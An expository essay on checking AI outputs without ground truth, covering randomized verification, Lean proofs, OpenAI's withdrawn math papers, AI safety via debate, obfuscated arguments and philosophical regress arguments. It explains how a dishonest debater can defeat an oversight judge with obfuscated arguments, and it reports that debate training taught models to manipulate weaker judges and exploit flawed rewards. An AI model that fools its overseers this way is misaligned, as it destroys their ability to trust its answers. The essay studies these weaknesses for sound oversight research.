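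A wrong C passes a single test with probability at most 1/2. Suppose C is wrong in row i and column j, and fix every entry of r except the j-th. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in row i by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both values. At least one of the two equally likely values therefore exposes the error. After 20 independent vectors, the chance of missing the error is at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full product.

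This guarantee is much stronger than an estimate based on agreement between judges. Twenty tests are enough for every pair of matrices and every wrong answer, so the evaluator can fix the number in advance. The probability comes from her own coin tosses, not from an assumption about how the system makes mistakes. She only has to do her own arithmetic correctly and toss the coins after the system has committed to C. A system that knew r would be (1, 0) could put all its errors in the second column, where the test would miss them.

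### Program checkers and interactive proofs

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this idea in 1989. Their *program checker* receives a program, an input and the program's answer, and it may run the program on other inputs. With high probability, the checker must accept the answer if the program is right on every input, and reject it if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other inputs, the checker may accept or reject it, so acceptance is evidence only for this answer, not for the whole program.

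One of their examples concerns networks of dots joined by lines. Two networks are *isomorphic* if rearranging the dots of one can produce the other. Suppose a program claims that two large networks are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to pick one of them, scrambles its dots and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to the first network. If the claim is true, a correct program can always tell which network the checker scrambled. If the claim is false, the scrambled copy could equally have come from either network, so the program's answer will match the coin only half the time. The chance that a false claim passes 20 rounds is therefore less than one in a million.

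An *interactive proof* replaces the program with an untrusted *prover*, who tries to convince a much weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, liken the prover to an AI model and the verifier to a person. The exchange must meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover can make the verifier accept it with high probability, such as at least 2/3.
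- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept it with more than a low probability, such as 1/3.

Repeating the exchange and taking the majority verdict brings both kinds of error as close to zero as the verifier likes.

Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that a verifier can check the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE in this way, using only *polynomial* time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long.

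### Formal proof

Every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a small program can check them all. In Lean, the language OpenAI used for its mathematical results, an author can postpone a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but a finished proof must contain no "sorry". Quartz reported that the proofs of ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026 met this standard. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

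If the checker works properly and the axioms are true, a theorem that passes is true as formally stated. But the checker can't confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a conjecture that a certain difference is never negative could become trivially true when formalised. A theorem can also be empty because nothing meets its conditions, so any claim about even numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 is provable. A mathematician therefore still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, though this usually takes far less reading than the proof.

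Writing a formal proof takes extra work too. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company said its model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

### What reviewers found in the 722 manuscripts

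OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release in October because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company's 14 revisions changed the statements and hypotheses of some results, as well as proofs and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit at OpenAI found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

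Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or correctable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about results without a Lean proof. Other readers couldn't get far enough into the papers to find errors. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Many papers still await an independent check, so the three withdrawals are only a minimum for the number of faulty papers.

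International Business Times reported that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. For a result with a complete Lean proof, the number of failures hardly matters, because the checker rejects invalid proofs however many the model submits. The number matters a great deal for results that people judge by reading. If 3,000 of the 4,000 attempts were wrong and reviewers passed 5 per cent of those, they would let through 150 faulty papers.

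### Debate between two AI systems

Most research questions can't be stated completely in formal terms. To answer whether caffeine helps students learn, for example, people have to judge which studies have serious flaws. Computer scientists represent such judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Shamir's theorem doesn't carry over to calculations that consult an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain why with a calculation whose result depends on thousands of oracle answers all being correct. A verifier facing a single untrusted prover would have to check every answer.

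*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes adding a second AI system to argue against the first. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. The paper treats this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

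Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes there are from 1 to 16. There are six, but Alice claims seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half, which really has two. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the range from 13 to 16, and then the range from 15 to 16, where Alice has to name a prime. She names 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. If the range ran to 2³⁰⁰, the debate would need only 300 halvings, and the judge would still only have to add Alice's counts and check whether one number is prime.

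Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom the best possible play, over polynomially many turns, leads to the right answer. Each turn adds a quantifier. In a debate of two statements, Alice can win if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge sides with her:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question and H is the judge's decision. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this one still holds when the judge consults an oracle.

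The judge only has to settle the last small step, but the debaters need unrealistic abilities. To catch a lie about the number of primes up to 2³⁰⁰, Bob has to know roughly where the false count is, and no known method could compute the true counts in a reasonable time.

### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this requirement for arguments that can be written out in full. Alice writes down every step of her argument, Bob points to a step that he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. In the basic version, where the same question always receives the same human judgement, the honest debater can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited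 computing power.

The judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge reads for a calculation made of simple logical steps, though its debaters again have unlimited computing power. If there are 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob disputes, one bit for the result Alice gave for that step, and two for the values that went into it.

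People don't always give the same answer, so the 2023 paper also treats each judgement as a random draw. In one example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves out those with clear flaws. For one study, she estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would say it has such a flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. In this version, an honest Alice defending a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5. If her claim is false and Bob is honest, she wins with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate can widen that gap.

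The number of judgements now grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the human answers. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion shifts by less than Kδ. A longer argument therefore needs no more judgements as long as K stays the same. But with the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 already requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement, so a practical version would have to work with far fewer.

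The debaters must also be able to predict the judge's answers very accurately. The theorem applies only to arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out every step can be impractical, so many protocols are *recursive*, like the debate about primes. Alice divides a claim into parts, Bob disputes one, and she divides that part again. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way to abuse this process that had already come up in experiments.

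Suppose x is the product of two different huge primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that x is not prime, so both know that exactly one of the ten claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take too long, so Bob has to guess which interval to dispute. If Alice divides each disputed interval into ten again, Bob has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing right five times in a row. If he guesses wrong, the debate ends in an interval that has no factors, and the judge sides with Alice.

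This is an *obfuscated argument*. Here the judge could avoid the problem by running the quick test, but for many questions there may be no test that the judge can understand. An obfuscated argument then looks just like a sound one, because Bob can't point to a flaw in either. So a capable opponent's failure to find a mistake is weak evidence that there is none.

### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. In the rounds before that, Alice earns rewards by finding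 inconsistencies between Bob's probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts.

As a simple case, suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither Alice nor Bob knows which, and a person can judge whichever one Alice picks. Bob gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true, and Alice picks one and bets that its chance is higher. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she gains nothing on average from the obfuscated argument, even though nobody has found the flaw.

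An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from them changes with probability at most ρε. With d as the number of times Alice can break down a claim, the theorem has two parts:

- *Completeness*: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable on nearly all questions, she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average on nearly all of them, whatever Bob does.
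- *Soundness*: whatever strategy Alice uses, there is one for Bob that keeps her average payoff to at most P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η can be as small as one likes. A smaller η requires more computing power from Bob.

So Alice's average payoff against a good enough Bob shows roughly how often she is right. The judge only has to decide the final subclaim.

The protocol protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects some sound ones. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a stable argument, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion follows the majority, and ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each step could mean that exactly one step is always wrong. With d = 5, raising ρ from 4 to 10 lowers the guaranteed payoff for honesty from 1 in 4,096 to 1 in a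 million. The smaller that payoff, the more debates a developer must run to train the systems. Mathematical proofs usually need every step, so the paper suggests giving mathematical subclaims to a checker such as Lean and using debate for the rest.

Bob's strategy also takes a lot of computation if Alice can name many subclaims at once. With q subclaims, the bound on his computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is ten. The guarantee concerns average payoffs over many questions, so the judge may still side with the wrong debater on a particular one. Soundness shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but he still has to learn it in training. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

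Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. They prove that a single prover is enough if the conclusion would stay the same even if up to a fraction ε of the human answers were wrong. The verifier then needs only random spot checks, and in one version the number of checks grows with 1/ε, not with the length of the calculation. For example, if a prover falsifies 1 per cent of the answers, 300 random checks will expose at least one false answer about 95 per cent of the time.

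### Experiments with human and AI judges

Experiments on debate up to 2024 gave mixed results. Researchers usually compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, whether or not that answer is right. Debate did better mainly when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and it didn't reliably help when the judge could see everything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported gains from training debaters against copies of themselves.

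In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, about which many already had strong opinions. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent. After a debate, AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

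In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge saw both the task and the proposed answer. One AI model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether it was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check. The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions.

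| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. The critic in those pairings was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique seems to provide nearly all the benefit. Elasky and colleagues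 acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general condition for when debate helps.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human decisions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each in three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the share of correct decisions from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while the change under consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, was not significant.

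That is a real improvement, but judges choosing between two statements were still wrong 42 per cent of the time. On related questions that the debaters hadn't discussed, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. This change was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0), though Carro and colleagues describe it as the benefit carrying over. AI judges gave inconsistent results. Without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be due to chance.

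Developers may also train models through debate, which can reward debaters for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught debaters to manipulate the judge. In another, models trained through debate exploited flawed rewards less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback.

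### When the judge is wrong about a small step

The debate theorems take the judge's answers as given. In the 2023 protocol, an honest debate leads to the conclusion the same judge would reach by checking every step, a check that could take far more time than anyone has. That conclusion is guaranteed to be true only if the judge's answers about the individual steps are sound.

Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 steps and the judge would wrongly reject ten of them. A dishonest Bob needs to find only one of those ten to win, so a judge who assesses 99 per cent of steps correctly could still reject every correct argument of that length. More time wouldn't help, because the judge would reject the same ten steps after reading the whole argument.

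Asking several people about the disputed step will remove most random errors, but not systematic ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can still work when the oracle gives wrong answers to some set of questions. Carro and colleagues tested juries as a possible remedy. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human juries from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved on their accuracy before the debate. When similar AI judges deliberated together, minorities that started out right gave in more often than minorities that started out wrong. If every available judge would reject the same valid step, an honest debater cannot get it accepted by appealing to another judge.

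## The closure problem: ending an inquiry that cannot converge

People have to decide whether to use an AI system's answer even when no further judge or argument would help. The *closure problem* is how they can legitimately end an inquiry when no available method is guaranteed to converge to the truth. The difficulty is in ending it legitimately, since every inquiry ends somehow, even if only for lack of money.

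Allan Franklin (1998) describes in *Experiment in Physics* how Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They stopped looking for errors when they got 1, the value their model of orbiting electrons predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and eventually agreed on a different value. An evaluator who stops checking an AI judge once its marks look plausible similarly risks accepting wrong marks.

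In this section, the "closure problem" is the question of when people may stop an inquiry, but the phrase has no single settled use. In the physics of turbulence, it means that averaging the equations of fluid flow leaves more unknowns than equations. Sociologists of science speak of closure when a controversy ends, whether or not the winning side is right. In epistemology, closure usually means the principle that knowledge extends to known consequences. For example, someone who knows that a number is divisible by six, and that all such numbers are even, is in a position to know that the number is even.

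### The regress of evaluators

Take the judge that marked 720 of the 1,000 answers right. One argument that nobody may rely on its marks has four premises:

1. A verdict is warranted only if someone has shown that the evaluator is reliable.
2. Showing this takes either the correct answers or another evaluator.
3. The correct answers are unavailable.
4. No evaluator can certify itself, and evaluators cannot certify themselves as a group by vouching for one another.

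So another judge has to certify this one, a third has to certify the second, and so on. Either the chain never ends or it ends with a judge that nobody has shown to be reliable. In both cases, no mark on any of the 1,000 answers is warranted. Voleti (2021), in *Experimenter's Regress*, compares this kind of argument to the philosophical problem of the criterion, in which people need a good method to recognise truths but can't tell which methods are good without already recognising some truths.

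The conclusion is hard to accept, because similar reasoning would count against thermometers and eyesight. At least one premise probably demands too much.

### Does anyone have to show that the judge is reliable?

Externalists, including process reliabilists, deny the first premise, because they think that the judge only has to be reliable.

Jonathan Vogel objected in 2000 that this would make it too easy to learn that a source is reliable. He imagined a driver who trusts her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning *bootstrapping*.

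An evaluator could do the same with an AI judge. She reads the judge's verdict that answer 1 is right, believes it, and counts one success for the judge. After 1,000 answers she has counted 1,000 successes and no failures, but a judge that decided its verdicts by coin toss would have got the same score. If the judge happens to be reliable, each of her steps seems acceptable under externalism, and so does her conclusion that the judge is reliable.

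Some externalists reply that a procedure that could never give a bad result is not a way of finding anything out. This is plausible, but it means the evaluator needs a test that the judge could fail. Externalism may therefore stop the regress from showing that no verdict is ever warranted, but it doesn't help her choose between two judges who disagree.

### Collins, Franklin and gravitational waves

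The sociologist Harry Collins described a laboratory version of the regress, the *experimenters' regress*, in which a correct result is one that comes from a good instrument, but a good instrument is one that gives correct results. His main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves with large metal bars. Six other experiments found none. Nobody had ever detected such waves, so there was no known signal for testing a detector. Collins argued that scientists ended the dispute by negotiation, influenced by factors such as their careers and what would be useful for their future work.

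Franklin, who has argued with Collins about this case for years, thinks physicists had good reasons to side with Weber's critics. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They put pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them, while Weber's method missed such pulses. When they tried Weber's method on their own data, they still saw no waves. Weber had also admitted a programming error that produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

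If Franklin is right, people can assess an instrument without knowing the answer to the disputed question or having a better instrument to check it against. For example, he says physicists can check that a new spectrometer shows the known lines of hydrogen. If they have dissolved a sample in oil, they can check that the oil's own spectrum appears. They can also rule out other explanations, as astronomers did before attributing signals from Saturn to electric discharges in its rings. Franklin says none of these strategies guarantees a correct result, and that physicists use as many as they conveniently can.

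Collins answers that the pulses need not have ended the dispute, because Weber could have denied that they resembled gravitational waves closely enough. He also says he never accused Weber's critics of being irrational.

In 2015 instruments detected gravitational waves far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered. Shells and Pebbles, a blog on the history of science, argues that this discovery seriously undermines sociological accounts like Collins's. The discovery does support the critics' verdict on Weber, but it came about forty years after they reached that verdict, so it can't have been their reason.

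I think Franklin's reply refutes the second premise as stated. But Collins is still right that calibration depends on an assumption about how closely the calibration signal resembles the real one. If an evaluator plants 50 sign errors in correct proofs and an AI judge finds 48 of them, she has good evidence that the judge catches sign errors, but this doesn't show whether it would notice a missing hypothesis.

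One of Franklin's strategies is to treat the results themselves as evidence that the instrument works. This strategy works less well for language models than for telescopes. Galileo's early telescope might have produced false spots of light, but it is hard to believe that false spots would have moved around Jupiter in accordance with Kepler's third law. A language model that has read about Kepler's law, however, could easily invent observations that obey it.

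An evaluator can also adjust an instrument until it gives the results she expects. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo was looking for particles with a third or two thirds of an electron's charge. At first his apparatus gave a continuous spread of charges, so he moved its plates further apart and then found only whole multiples of the electron's charge. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, considers an experiment successful when the apparatus, the theory of the apparatus and the theory of the phenomenon support one another. Franklin objects that another physicist, William Fairbank, achieved the same mutual support but reported fractional charges, and the two physicists couldn't both be right. Franklin thinks Morpurgo's first results were suspect because they contradicted decades of earlier measurements. Someone who rewrites an AI judge's instructions until its pass rate looks sensible needs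 a similar independent check.

### What a judge cannot learn about itself

The third premise, that the correct answers are unavailable, holds for the disputed questions but rarely for all related questions. Planted errors and questions that people have recently answered can therefore serve as tests, within the limits already described.

As for the fourth premise, a judge's contradictions can show that it is unreliable. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) formally explains why a judge cannot discover all its own limits. The theory describes each judge by its *partition*, which groups together possible inputs that the judge can't distinguish from one another.

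Suppose every input is a worked solution whose final answer is a digit from 0 to 9 and whose reasoning is either valid or flawed. There are then 20 possible inputs. A judge that reads only final answers sorts them into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. If P(s) is what the judge perceives when shown solution s, any verdict it computes from this has the form g(P(s)). So

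if P(s) = P(t), then g(P(s)) = g(P(t)).

The judge must give the same verdict on a valid and a flawed solution that both end in 7. It must also give the same report about itself in both cases, so its reports can't reveal what it is missing. This applies only when the judge sees the solutions separately, because a page that shows both is a new input, and the judge might notice that they differ.

A judge faces a similar limit when it tests another system. In Mahran's *echo test*, the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it can't distinguish from that input. A system that confuses 3 with 8 must give both the same reply, so it fails on at least one. A system that reads only final answers can pass, and so can one that also reads the reasoning. Passing every test therefore shows that a system can make at least the distinctions the evaluator makes, but not whether it can make more.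 Only a sharper evaluator could establish that, and people could then ask about that evaluator's limits. Mahran concludes that the regress has no privileged end point.

The results about the echo test depend on several assumptions:

- A system's reply depends only on what it perceives of the current input, and it remembers nothing from earlier ones.
- Replies reach the evaluator unchanged, and the evaluator can perceive them in the same way as the inputs it sends.
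- Each group of inputs that the evaluator distinguishes contains at least one possible reply.
- The evaluator tests every input, or at least both members of any pair that the system confuses.

A system that replies at random may pass by luck. Mahran proves that if the evaluator can tell two inputs apart but the system can't, the system passes on both at most a quarter of the time. If the evaluator tests each input five times, the system's chance of passing every test is less than one in 1,000. Mahran acknowledges that nobody can test every input in practice, and that real perception is a matter of degree.

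The theory doesn't show enough to support the regress argument. It concerns the distinctions a system can make, and a system that copies its input makes every distinction but can't solve anything. An evaluator also doesn't need to know everything a judge can perceive. If she wants the judge to catch flawed reasoning, she needs evidence that it does so reliably, and Franklin's strategies can provide some.

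### Five ways to end an inquiry

Suppose the evaluator can't find out how many of the 1,000 answers are correct by doing more marking. She can still end her inquiry in five ways, but not all of them entitle her to say something true about the answers.

The evaluator can accept a weaker kind of convergence. Suppose the system answered "yes" when asked whether an inequality holds in every dimension, and a computer can test the inequality in one dimension after another. As with the ravens, no fixed number of tests is enough, but she can accept "yes" until the computer finds a counterexample. This policy is sure to reach the right answer eventually, though the answer she gives today may be wrong. The policy won't help if the only evidence is the verdicts of judges who all learned the same mistake.

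New kinds of evidence can do more. If experts test a random 100 of the answers in a laboratory and find 70 correct, the evaluator can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system's accuracy is within about 9 percentage points of 70 per cent. Her conclusion is as well justified as her trust in the laboratory. Sometimes she has to change what she records. Franklin recounts that the designers of one particle physics experiment in the 1970s set it to record only events that produced a particle called a muon. The weak neutral currents that physicists later wanted to find produce no muon, so the original design would have missed them however much data it collected. The experimenters had to change the trigger, which selected the events to record.

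In Mahran's theory, another evaluator adds new distinctions exactly when it can tell apart two inputs that the existing evaluators together can't. A second judge that reads only final answers adds no distinctions to the first. A judge that reads only the reasoning can sort the 20 solutions into only two groups, but together with the first judge it can tell all 20 apart.

The evaluator can also narrow the question. Suppose 250 of the questions are mathematical and the system has supplied formal proofs for 240 of its answers. If a proof checker accepts those proofs and mathematicians confirm that the formal statements match the questions, she can say that at least 96 per cent of the mathematical answers are right. This conclusion is still about whether the answers are true, but it doesn't cover the other 750, and readers may forget that. She could instead ask whether three named experts would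 accept each answer. She can find that out by asking them, but she will learn about the experts' judgments rather than whether the answers are true.

The evaluator can keep the original question and report a range. If she knows that the judge passes at least 90 per cent of right answers and at most 30 per cent of wrong ones, its 720 passes imply that between 600 and 800 of the 1,000 answers are right. That range is correct if her assumptions are. If she knows nothing about the judge, the number of right answers could be anything from 0 to 1,000, and she might as well abstain. Abstaining avoids error but doesn't help a doctor who needs an answer today.

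The last option is to decide by what is at stake or by convention. Under the same assumptions, at least 600 of the 720 answers that passed (83 per cent) are right. Suppose a follow-up experiment on one of them costs £1,000 and brings in £5,000 if the answer is right. The experiment is worth doing if the chance of success is above 20 per cent, so the evaluator can go ahead without knowing exactly how many of the answers are right. A clinic that wants to be 90 per cent sure before treating patients should hold back. Neither decision requires a claim that a particular answer is true.

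Conventions can also end disputes. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* illustrates an account by Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms with Alice and Bob, who both want the last cookie. Alice says it would give her 1 unit of happiness and Bob says 3.5, but their units may differ, and there is no common scale for comparing them. On this account, there is no fact about which of them should have the cookie. If Bob lets Alice have it, they have settled on a convention that could have been different.

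This may be a good way to think about cookies. A laboratory could similarly count an answer as right if two of its three judges pass it. This would avoid a lot of argument, but it wouldn't affect whether the compound blocks the receptor. A convention can establish the truth only when agreement makes the answer correct, as it does for which side of the road to drive on.

### A guarantee of agreement

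People and AI systems might instead discuss the answers until they agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that rational agents can reach approximate agreement this way, even if they start with different beliefs. Let f be the quantity in question, such as the share of the 1,000 answers that are right. Two agents i and k agree if, after they have exchanged messages,

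Pr(|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ[f] is what agent i expects f to be, given what it knows. In words, their expectations are very probably within ε of each other.

The criterion doesn't include the true value of f. If ε is 0.02 and one agent expects the share to be 90 per cent while the other expects 91, they count as agreeing, even if the real figure is 70. Two judges who learned from the same faulty textbook could meet the criterion before exchanging any messages. The proof therefore guarantees consensus but not convergence to the truth. This is less of a defect for Nayebi's purpose, because he is studying how to align AI systems with what people want, and a system could achieve that while sharing people's mistakes about the facts.

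Even consensus can be expensive. With M tasks, N agents and D possible states of the world, Nayebi's procedure needs a number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

D is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a 302-digit number, if a state specifies which of the 1,000 answers are right, but only 1,001 if it specifies just how many are right. For some tasks and starting beliefs, the work required grows at least in proportion to MN² whatever procedure is used. Nayebi therefore recommends narrowing the objectives by agreeing on a short list of values and concentrating on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

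### Bridges and moral questions

On one view, engineers converge on answers because they can build a disputed bridge and see whether it collapses. No such failure exposes a mistaken theory of justice, so philosophers can disagree about it forever. On this view, moral questions get settled only when an institution can no longer avoid deciding them, and philosophers then adjust their theories to fit the decision.

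The definition of death fits this account quite well. Once ventilators could keep a patient breathing after the brain had stopped working, and surgeons could transplant organs, hospitals needed to know which patients were dead. In 1968 a Harvard committee made up mostly of doctors proposed a definition based on brain death. Legislators adopted it, and the philosophical dispute lost most of its practical importance. If the account is right, courts and insurers will settle whether an AI system is conscious, because they will have to decide who is liable for what it does.

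Critics object that philosophers do face constraints, though not material ones. Logical positivists held, roughly, that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or experience could verify it. Many philosophers abandoned the view because it failed its own test. A defender can reply that eliminating one theory leaves many others, and that philosophers still haven't converged on whether moral realism is true.

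Another objection is that institutions can turn a dogma into an official answer without showing that it is correct. If the outcome of the American Civil War had made slavery wrong, a Confederate victory would have made it right. Defenders of the argument also say that some settlements last longer because they fit better with people's other beliefs and science. Critics answer that if so, moral answers have properties that people can discover, and answering a moral question involves more than making a decision.

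The argument explains well how many moral disputes end, but it doesn't show that they have no correct answers. A hospital that must allocate its last ventilator tonight needs a rule, and it may be right to adopt one before anybody has settled the philosophy. The rule ends the dispute on the basis of stakes and convention.

### When reflection ends in different places

Philosophers also have a method for ending moral inquiries, which John Rawls named *reflective equilibrium* in 1971. People compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases. When the two conflict, they revise whichever seems less certain, and they continue until no conflicts remain.

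Suppose two doctors accept the principle that hospitals should save as many years of life as possible, but also share the judgement that a patient of 80 has as strong a claim to the last ventilator as a patient of 30. They notice that these beliefs conflict. One doctor is surer of the principle, so she gives up the judgement and treats the younger patient. The other is surer of the judgement, so he gives up the principle and holds a lottery. Each doctor's beliefs are now consistent, and more reflection of the same kind won't lead them to agree.

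The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog raises the same worry about superintelligent AI in *Can AI do philosophy?*. Careful reasoning might make a system's beliefs consistent but still leave it in error if it began from the wrong starting point. Petersen (2020) points out a regress for values as well in *Machines learning values*, since judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard.

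One response is to treat the procedure as defining the right answer, rather than as a way of finding an independent one. *Learning values, or defining them?* argues that making a procedure converge on something nobody has defined is very hard, so people should ask whether the procedure is itself a good definition of human values. If reflective equilibrium defines what is right, both doctors are right, each relative to their own starting point. This solves the convergence problem by giving up the idea that a careful, consistent person could still be morally mistaken. A moral realist will want to keep that idea, and must then accept that at least one of the doctors has faithfully followed the method to a false conclusion.

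### AI systems as philosophers

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Wei Dai compares philosophy with drawing hands. Image generators at the time often gave people six fingers. Dai expected developers to fix this, because anyone can recognise a bad hand and developers can photograph as many good ones as they need. In philosophy, good examples are scarce, people don't understand well what makes reasoning good, and they can't easily tell whether a system is improving. Dai fears that AI systems might seem to improve at philosophy without improving enough, and that more people would then trust them.

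People also disagree about what good philosophy is. A reader of Dai's post points out that analytic philosophers and phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience, often dismiss each other's work as hardly philosophy. Each group would want an AI philosopher to belong to its own tradition. Dai's partial plan is to first work out what both groups are doing, probably by analytic methods, and then decide how to proceed. A phenomenologist could fairly object that this lets one tradition set the standard for judging both.

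In 2026 Bentham's Bulldog proposed an "escalating ladder" in which human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reached the graders' preferred conclusions. Developers would use the grades to build systems somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The proposal assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, though they couldn't have written it.

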